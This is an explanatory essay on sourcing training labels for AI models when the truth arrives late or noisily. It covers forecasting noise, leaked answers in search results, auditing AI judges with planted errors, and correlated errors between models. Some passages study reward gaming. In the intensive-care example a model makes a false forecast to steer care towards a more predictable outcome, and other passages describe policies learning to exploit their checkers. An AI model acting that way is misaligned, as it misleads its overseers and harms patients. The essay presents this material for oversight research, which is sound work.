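The trained model lost an average of $4,495 per run on a business kept out of training, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The change in behaviour was clearer, with the trained model withdrawing protection from customers about once per run instead of about six times.

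A failed continuation contains five to thirty mornings of decisions, and the label does not show which decision was wrong. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, notes that a forecast's yes-or-no outcome likewise reveals little about which search or reasoning step helped.

### How little one outcome shows

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one model forecasts 0.6 and another 0.7. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

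(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This gives 0.24 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, a difference of 0.01. But on any one question the worse forecast will probably score better. If the event happens, the 0.7 forecast scores better than the 0.6 forecast by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16), and if it doesn't, the 0.7 forecast scores worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36).

The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.098. For the average difference to reach two standard errors, the number of independent questions n must satisfy

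0.01 = 2 × 0.098/√n,

which gives n ≈ 380. A hospital with ten such cases a year would need 38 years to show that the second model was worse.

If the model says flatly that the biopsy will show excess copper, and a reliable biopsy shows a normal level, that single result proves the claim wrong. If the model instead gives a 70% chance of excess copper, neither result can prove the forecast wrong.

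Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much this noise harms training. He took maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. A small Qwen model trained on the answers themselves got about 75% right. When Levy replaced each answer with the result of one weighted coin flip, recorded as 0 or 100, the model got about 65% right, no better than the 67.5% from rewarding only the correct format. In another experiment, models trained on the outcomes of real events learned to answer 50% to every question. Training on market prices, which estimate the outcome before it is known, worked better.

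Levy later wrote that his training method had weakened the results based on outcomes. He used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. If an event happens 60% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 scores better than one of 0.6 by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't. The division makes these gaps equal in size, so 0.7 wins on average because it does better more often. By the same logic, 0.8 beats 0.7, and so on up to certainty. In the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after standard GRPO, compared with only 8% without the division.

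### Answers that leak into a replay

Replays often rely on a search engine's date filter to hide the outcome. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested such filters on about 390 settled questions. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page that passed the filter contained strong evidence from after the cutoff. For 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, a page gave the answer outright. On 93 questions with strong leaked evidence, a model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the leaking pages.

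One of these pages was a missile database from 2017 that its owners had kept updating. Another was a 2016 article shown beside a link to news of a 2023 missile launch. A page can even leak an answer by omission. One timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 and listed no war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be a war by 2024.

Leaks reward the model for looking up the answer, which it can't do for a new patient, though they don't make the labels wrong. The best protection is to save the evidence while the question is still open. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) searched four services every two days for 150 open questions and saved the results to replay once the outcomes were known. When they repeated the searches after the questions had settled, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of questions, despite date filters.

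The model may also remember the outcome from its original training, and a vague memory is enough to distort the score. Suppose the model would forecast 0.4 without that memory and the event happened, giving a Brier score of 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, cuts the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement a perfect memory would give.

Developers often test for such memories by comparing a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a difference in these scores is weak evidence of such memories. Four of five leading models did better on older questions even though every question was settled after their training data ended, because a model's legitimate knowledge also becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking instead for a sudden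 jump in scores at the training cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, a 2026 paper, checks individual forecasts for leaks by splitting the model's reasoning into claims and tracing when each became known. For a training set, the simplest precaution is to use only events that settled after the model's release.

### Wrongly recorded outcomes

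*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for an automated system that looked up outcomes. Errors at that rate can make a large share of an accurate model's negative labels wrong. If 5% of 10,000 flat claims are wrong and the overseer records 5% of outcomes incorrectly, 475 wrong claims and 475 correct ones receive negative labels, so only half of the negative labels are correct.

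Some errors come from the wording of a question. One market in Levy's data was on whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by a certain date, and under its rules intercepted missiles did not count as a breach. A model summarising the news gave the answer as a definite yes, while traders put the chance below 1%.

The hospital should therefore write down what will count as confirmation before the evidence arrives. It could also have two pathologists read a sample of the biopsies without seeing the model's diagnoses. Their rate of disagreement would give a rough idea of how often the recorded outcome is wrong, though it would miss any mistakes they both make.

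### Outcomes of actions nobody took

The wholesaler's records show what customers bought, but not what they would have bought if the shelves had been full. If a model buys too little stock, the resulting low sales may lead it to underestimate demand.

The hospital has a similar problem if it follows up only the diagnoses that its doctors doubt. Suppose they doubt 200 of 1,000 diagnoses and half of these are wrong, while 5% of the other 800 are wrong. The hospital finds 100 errors and misses the 40 that convinced its doctors, so training would not penalize the most persuasive mistakes.

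Following up a random sample of the remaining cases would reveal the problem. If the hospital follows up 80 of the 800, each error it finds should count ten times, for the same reason that the decision market raised its payout on randomly chosen studies. In a simulation, researchers can also try the action the model didn't take. Bansal and colleagues replayed episodes in which a model had noted that it should buy more stock but often had not done so. Placing those orders raised the result by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

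### Good decisions with bad luck

If a treatment cures 90% of patients, grading by outcome would label a sound recommendation wrong for the other 10%. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, a 2026 paper on training forecasters, warns that a lucky guess can likewise receive a higher reward than a well-supported forecast.

An overseer can control for luck by comparing decisions that face the same random events. In the wholesale simulation, all continuations from the same morning had the same random events, so differences in their results came from what the model did. From one morning, two continuations beat the recorded run by $907 and $748, and two fell short by $94 and $105. Outside a simulation, the overseer has to average over many cases instead.

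Averaging helps less when the outcomes of many cases depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who treats one candidate's victory in an evenly matched election as certain and bases every other forecast on it. Half the time, that candidate wins and the forecaster gets excellent scores on dozens of questions at once. An overseer should therefore test a model over several separate periods, with different major events in each.

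### Questions that settle early

Suppose 40 of 100 patients will relapse within five years, at a steady rate. After one year, eight have relapsed, but nobody yet knows which of the others will stay well. If a hospital trains a model only on patients whose outcomes are known, every example is a relapse, and the model learns to predict relapse for everyone.

The same bias affects forecasting data. One set of questions that had settled by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have settled that early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set had settled early, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. The remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer would be known by the grading date. The hospital in the example would have to wait the full five years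 or ask about relapse within one year instead.

Training on questions that resolve quickly may also teach models to forecast only the near future. FutureWorld trained its models only on events one day ahead, and Paleka and colleagues warn that training in date order also favours short-range forecasting. Reporting scores separately by how far ahead the event is would show whether the skill carries over to longer-range forecasts.

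### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can alter the event it predicts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The table shows the expected Brier score for several forecasts.

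| Forecast chance of death | Extra care | Actual chance of death | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

No forecast matches the outcome it leads to. A forecast of exactly 70% scores best, but the patient then gets no extra care. Ordinary training would move the forecast back and forth across the threshold, but a model that had learned to choose forecasts for their score would settle on 70%.

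The unit could ask for two forecasts of the patient's risk of death, one with extra care and one without, and choose the option with the lower risk. But it can grade only the forecast for the option it chooses. Suppose the true risks are 20% with extra care and 90% without. If the model reports both honestly, the patient gets the care and the model's expected score is 0.16. If it falsely predicts 95% with care, the patient goes without, and the expected score improves to 0.09 because the outcome is now easier to predict.

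Hudson's solution is to have two models compete and to reward each by how far its score beats the other's. For each option, the unit uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. Suppose both models falsely predict 95% with care. If one switches to the honest 20%, the unit still uses the other's 95%, so the patient gets the care. The honest model then scores 0.16 and its rival 0.72, where lower is better. Steering the unit towards a more predictable outcome no longer helps a model, because it improves the rival's score just as much.

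The proof assumes that both models have access to the true probabilities. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, competition prevented this manipulation and removed it from models that had already learned it. Hudson has not tested the method on real decisions.

The hospital could check for such effects by hiding the forecasts from doctors in a random sample of cases, where this is safe, and comparing the outcomes. Training on past cases avoids the problem, since a forecast can't change what has already happened. But a model trained this way might still learn to manipulate once its forecasts affect decisions.

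### How long to wait

A short-term measure gives labels sooner but may reward the wrong thing. In an early attempt, Bansal and colleagues trained a model on a daily score for restocking individual items. The score rose but 90-day profit fell, because the purchases shared delivery fees and cash, and unsold stock aged from one day to the next. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it trained a model by grading treatments on the patient's symptoms a week later. A steroid may ease symptoms quickly without treating the disease, so the model would learn to recommend steroids.

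Before using a short-term measure, the hospital should check how often that measure agreed with the final outcome in older cases. It should repeat the check during training, because the policy may learn to improve the measure without improving the outcome. Consistency checks can give another early signal of forecast quality, but they also need to be checked against real outcomes.

Waiting longer also has a drawback. By the time a five-year outcome is available to grade an answer, the hospital will probably have replaced the model that gave it, and the new model may make different mistakes.

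Delayed grading is unsuitable for irreversible harm. If a wrong diagnosis leads to a fatal treatment, the death provides a correct negative label, but too late to help the patient. The hospital has to use another source of labels to reject such treatments in advance, even if that means rejecting some good treatments too. A record without deaths is weak reassurance, because a treatment that kills one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of killing none of the first 100.

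## Testing and combining the sources before using their labels

The hospital can test a source on past patients before training a model on the source's labels. For many of these patients, a biopsy or the later course of the illness has made the diagnosis certain. The hospital hides that diagnosis from the source, asks the source to label the model's answer, and checks the label against the diagnosis. Zhou similarly used an answer key to audit a judge that never saw it.

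### Planting errors in known cases

If the model is usually right, the past cases will contain few of its errors, so the hospital may have to insert some. It could replace a diagnosis with that of a similar disease, change a laboratory value, or delete the test result that rules out a competing diagnosis.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, nearly always with four errors per copy: a false citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a more general fault, such as a contradiction. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. They left a fourth copy unaltered to measure how often a reviewer objected without cause. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have trained on the originals.

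The best of 12 AI reviewers caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics, and a different one caught 81% in machine learning. Given the same one-sentence instruction, three leading models caught 61%, 37% and 12% of the astrophysics errors. An overseer therefore can't assume one leading model is as good a source as another.

Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first set was so obvious that Litvak had to replace it, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. The best system then caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure taken, and no system flagged that some measures might be unreported.

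As Litvak points out, nobody knows how closely these planted errors resemble errors in real papers. The hospital should therefore also test the source on the model's own mistakes, even if it has only a few.

### Counting missed errors and false rejections separately

A source that flags everything catches every planted error, so the test also needs correct answers. The best system in Litvak's study caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, and Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were right.

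Zubeldia and colleagues used the unaltered copies for this. For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of the flags on these copies were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the flags about general issues. The hospital should likewise count mistakes separately for each kind of claim, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate for one kind is high.

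Once the hospital knows the share d of wrong answers that the source flags and the share f of correct ones, it can estimate how often the model errs on new patients. A correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) amounts to

w = (F − f)/(d − f),

where F is the share of all answers that the source flags and w is the share that are wrong. Take the source that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If it flags 240 of 1,000 answers, then w = (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.2, so about 200 of them are wrong.

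A precise estimate requires many known cases. Lee and colleagues' formula puts the best mix in this example at about three correct answers for every wrong one. Even with 200 known cases in that ratio, the estimate of the model's accuracy is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Label precision is even less certain. With 150 known correct answers, f could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. At 5%, about 84% of the 240 flags would be right, and at 15%, only about 46% would be.

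Checking a sample of flags directly is more precise, if someone can do it. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, had people check 316 flags to measure precision and planted 90 mistakes to measure how many the checker missed. The hospital's doctors could check flags this way for past patients but not for unsolved cases.

### Rejecting for the right reason

A source can reject a wrong answer because of a flaw that isn't there, as the judge did when a false calculation led it to reject a faulty random-walk program. A simple count of correct verdicts would include this one, although the same false reasoning could lead the source to reject a correct answer.

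*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) introduces five datasets for checking the reason behind a verdict. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and specialist subjects including law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions, some correct and some flawed, usually with a record of what the flaw is or where it first appears. A model judges whether a solution is flawed and identifies the error, and a second model compares its explanation with the record. The table shows the best model's results on four tasks. The F1 score treats "correct" as the positive class.

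| Task | Verdict (F1) | Flawed solutions whose error the model identified |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| Problems that apply a theorem | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |

The two columns use different measures, so the gap between them is hard to interpret, but the two measures can rank models differently. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at identifying the error. An overseer who tested only verdicts would have rated the three about the same.

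The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for a faulty reason. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Recchia and colleagues note that experts often disagreed on this task, so some cases may be ambiguous. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The hospital could record why each wrong diagnosis in its test set is wrong, then count a rejection as a success only if the source gives that reason or another that the doctors can confirm. This test doesn't work for sources that give no reason, such as a market price or a vote.

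### Repeating the test during training

According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a useful checker must be accurate, use few resources and be hard to exploit. A test before training measures accuracy and resource use, but only training shows whether the policy will learn to exploit the checker.

The same judge can also perform very differently on different models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J, the share of correct answers a judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the more accurate one look worse. A policy late in training may differ from the same policy early in training as much as one model differs from another, so the hospital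 can't rely on error rates it measured at the start.

At regular intervals, the hospital should have the current policy answer the known cases again and send those answers to the source, because old answers and planted errors don't contain any tricks the policy has learned since. Suppose the source missed 20 of 100 wrong answers before training. If it later misses 40 of 100, chance is an unlikely explanation and the hospital should stop training. A rise to 28 could easily be noise. The test requires more known cases as the policy improves. If the policy errs on only 5% of cases, the hospital needs about 2,000 known cases to collect 100 wrong answers.

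The hospital must keep the known cases out of the training data. It should also save some of them for a final test, because repeatedly choosing the policy version that looks best on one set of cases makes the results on that set too optimistic.

### Combining two sources

Suppose the hospital has a second source with the same error rates, and both sources label the same 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both flag 0.8 × 0.8 × 200 = 128 wrong answers and 0.1 × 0.1 × 800 = 8 correct ones, so 94% of the answers flagged by both are wrong. If the sources always agree, they flag the same 160 wrong answers and 80 correct ones, and precision stays at 67%, the same as with one source.

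If the two sources are independent, requiring both flags catches 64% of the errors, compared with 80% for either source alone. Pooling the flags, so that one from either source is enough, catches 192 of the 200 errors but also rejects 152 correct answers, which lowers precision to 56%. Litvak found a similar gain from pooling. All the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, though nobody counted the additional false flags. Pooling is therefore better for finding answers to check than for producing training labels.

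The known cases can show how independent the sources are. If each source flags 10% of 300 correct answers and their mistakes are independent, their flags should overlap on about 1%, or three answers. If they overlap on 15, the sources share many of their false alarms. The hospital should make the same comparison for missed errors.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two language models rarely make independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one collection of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random.

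More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for how often accurate models agree because they are right. Upgrading both of the hospital's sources could therefore make each more accurate but their agreement less informative. Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

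In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. By the same formula used for a jury of copies, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct, so some of these "mistakes" may reflect ambiguous sentences. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

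Forecasts seem to be even more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 settled questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This figure probably exaggerates the dependence between the models, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcomes are the same for all three models. Under this definition, the errors of a forecaster who always says 40% and another who always says 60% have a correlation of 1, although the two never agree.

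Kohli's judges had an average error correlation of 0.39. If the hospital's two sources were correlated to that degree on both wrong and correct answers, they would both flag about 140 wrong answers and 36 correct ones. An answer flagged by both would then be wrong about 80% of the time, compared with 67% if the sources always agreed and 94% if they were independent.

### Making the sources more independent

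Choosing models from different companies helps very little. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs of judges each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike.

Giving one source different information is more promising. A judge that reads the patient's file and a laboratory test that measures copper can both be wrong, but there are few reasons for both to be wrong about the same patient. Tools can have a similar effect. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, a reviewer that had to open the cited papers caught 47% of the false citations, while no other system caught more than 27%. A coding agent among them could have fetched the papers but never did, so an overseer should require a source to use its tools. In machine learning, opening the papers gave no clear advantage, perhaps because the models had already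 learned that literature.

People can also add independence. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes. A delayed outcome usually adds the most independence because it is based on later evidence.

### Comparing the sources

The table compares the sources. Costs assume that models do the work unless the entry mentions people.

| Source | What a flag proves | What the overseer must assume | Delay | Cost | Typical missed error | Typical false rejection |
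|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | The answer looks wrong to the judge | Wrong answers look wrong | Seconds | Very low | A neat, plausible solution with a mistake in it | A correct answer that looks odd |
| Judge that answers first | The judge reached a different answer | The judge can solve the problem | Minutes | Low | A mistake the judge also makes | A correct answer to a problem the judge can't solve |
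| Specialists who rule out options | A specialist excluded this option | The list is complete and specialists recognise their own cases | Days | High (people) | A wrong option that nobody asked about | A rare case the specialist didn't recognise |
| Critique or debate | An objection convinced the judge | The judge can check the objection | Minutes | Low | A flaw the critic can't locate | An invented flaw |
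| Cross-examination | Two of the model's statements seem to conflict | The original claim is the false one | Minutes | Low | A mistake the model repeats consistently | A true claim that a false reply contradicts |
| Consistency check | At least one of several answers is wrong | The rule linking the answers is valid | Minutes | Low | A coherent set of false answers | The correct half of a contradictory pair |
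| Repeated answers | The model usually answers differently | The most common answer is right | Minutes | Low to moderate | A mistake that recurs in most samples | A correct minority answer |
| Prediction market | Traders doubt the claim | Traders are informed and a test will settle enough claims | Days to weeks | High (people) | A false claim that traders find credible | A true claim that traders find doubtful |
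| Peer prediction | A report didn't help predict other reports | Reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and they don't collude | Minutes to days | Low to high | A mistake that all reviewers share | The report of the only reviewer who knew |
| Delayed outcome | Later events contradict the answer | The record is correct and luck played little part | Days to years | Low to very high | A bad decision that turned out well | A good decision that turned out badly |

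### Choosing sources for research proposals

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 research proposals written by a model and enough money for 60 pilot experiments. It first has to decide what "wrong" means. The researchers in the *TASTE* study disagreed partly because they valued importance and novelty differently, so there may be no correct answer to whether a proposal is bad. The laboratory therefore chooses a narrower definition. It calls a proposal wrong if its experiment could not detect the effect it predicts, which a pilot can usually determine.

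Several sources in the table are unsuitable because a market would need too many traders, full outcomes would take years, and open-ended proposals have no short answers to vote on. The laboratory therefore picks a critic that must name a specific fault in the design. As a second source, it writes a program that simulates each experiment with the predicted effect built in and checks whether the planned analysis finds it. Because the critic reads the proposal and the program analyzes simulated data, their mistakes should have little in common.

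Suppose tests on old proposals show that both sources have the error rates in the running example, with no sign of dependence. The 1,000 new proposals would then divide as follows.

| Flags | Proposals | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 136 | 128 | 94% |
| One source | 208 | 64 | 31% |
| Neither | 656 | 8 | 1% |

The laboratory can label a proposal wrong if it has two flags, accept it if it has none, and withhold the label if it has one, as 208 proposals do. The hospital's method of comparing losses for market prices also works here, with withholding as a third option. If a missed error and a false rejection each count as a loss of 1 and a lost training example counts as 0.1, the average loss for a proposal with one flag is 0.31 if it is accepted, 0.69 if it is rejected and 0.1 if it is left unlabelled.

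The laboratory should drop unlabelled proposals from the training update. If it gave them a middling reward, the policy could gain by writing proposals that the two sources disagree on. The laboratory should also track how many labels it withholds, since a policy trained only on clear cases may not improve on difficult ones.

The laboratory can then test these assumptions by running pilots on 20 proposals picked at random from each group. About 19 of the 20 with two flags should prove wrong. If only 13 do, the sources share more false alarms on the new proposals than they did on the old ones. The 20 picked from the 656 without flags should usually contain no errors, and each error found there represents about 33 that both sources missed. The pilots on proposals with one flag also give the laboratory 20 reliable labels where it had none.

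### From known cases to unsolved ones

The known cases have all been solved, but the hospital needs labels for unsolved ones. Suppose the source flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones on past patients, but 50% and 30% on unsolved cases. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong in each group, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong falls from 67% to 29%, and the test on past patients would not reveal this drop.

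*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the same problem in AI safety research. Developers might train AI systems to do research on tasks people can grade and hope the skill carries over to tasks people can't. But they would have to predict whether it does, because they can't grade the results. Bowkis and colleagues add that training AI systems for human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

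A source's performance can differ even between two subjects where the answers are known. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 58% of the planted citation errors in machine learning papers but only 18% in astrophysics.

The hospital could partly test the source by treating hard cases with known answers as though they were unsolved. It would choose the source's instructions and thresholds using easy past cases, then measure the source's mistakes on the hard ones. If the source catches 90% of errors on the easiest cases and 60% on the hardest, it will probably catch fewer still on unsolved ones. A steady rate would be encouraging, though the unsolved cases could still differ in some other way.

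Experiments on training suggest that such transfer is limited. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six collections into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The models improved most on neighbouring levels, and when the gap in difficulty was large, they sometimes did worse than before training. Earlier studies they review had more encouraging results. In one, models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. In another, which is more relevant to a source of labels, models trained to score answers could transfer from easy to hard tasks even when models trained to write answers did not.

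Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty using the results of thousands of models and found that this measure had little relation to what people consider difficult. The hospital should therefore sort its cases by how often models get them wrong, as well as by how hard the doctors found them.

Training can also transfer better in one direction between kinds of task than in the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on chat prompts with a reward model, which scores answers by learned preferences, improved performance on mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. But on open-ended tasks, the gains from training with a checker levelled off regardless of which prompts were used. Good results on checkable tasks are therefore weak evidence that a source will work on open-ended ones.

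A more direct test is to have the source label the unsolved cases now, store its verdicts, and compare them with the truth whenever a new test or a later symptom settles a case. This measures the source on the patients whose cases are unsolved, but it is slow, and the cases that get solved may be easier than the rest.
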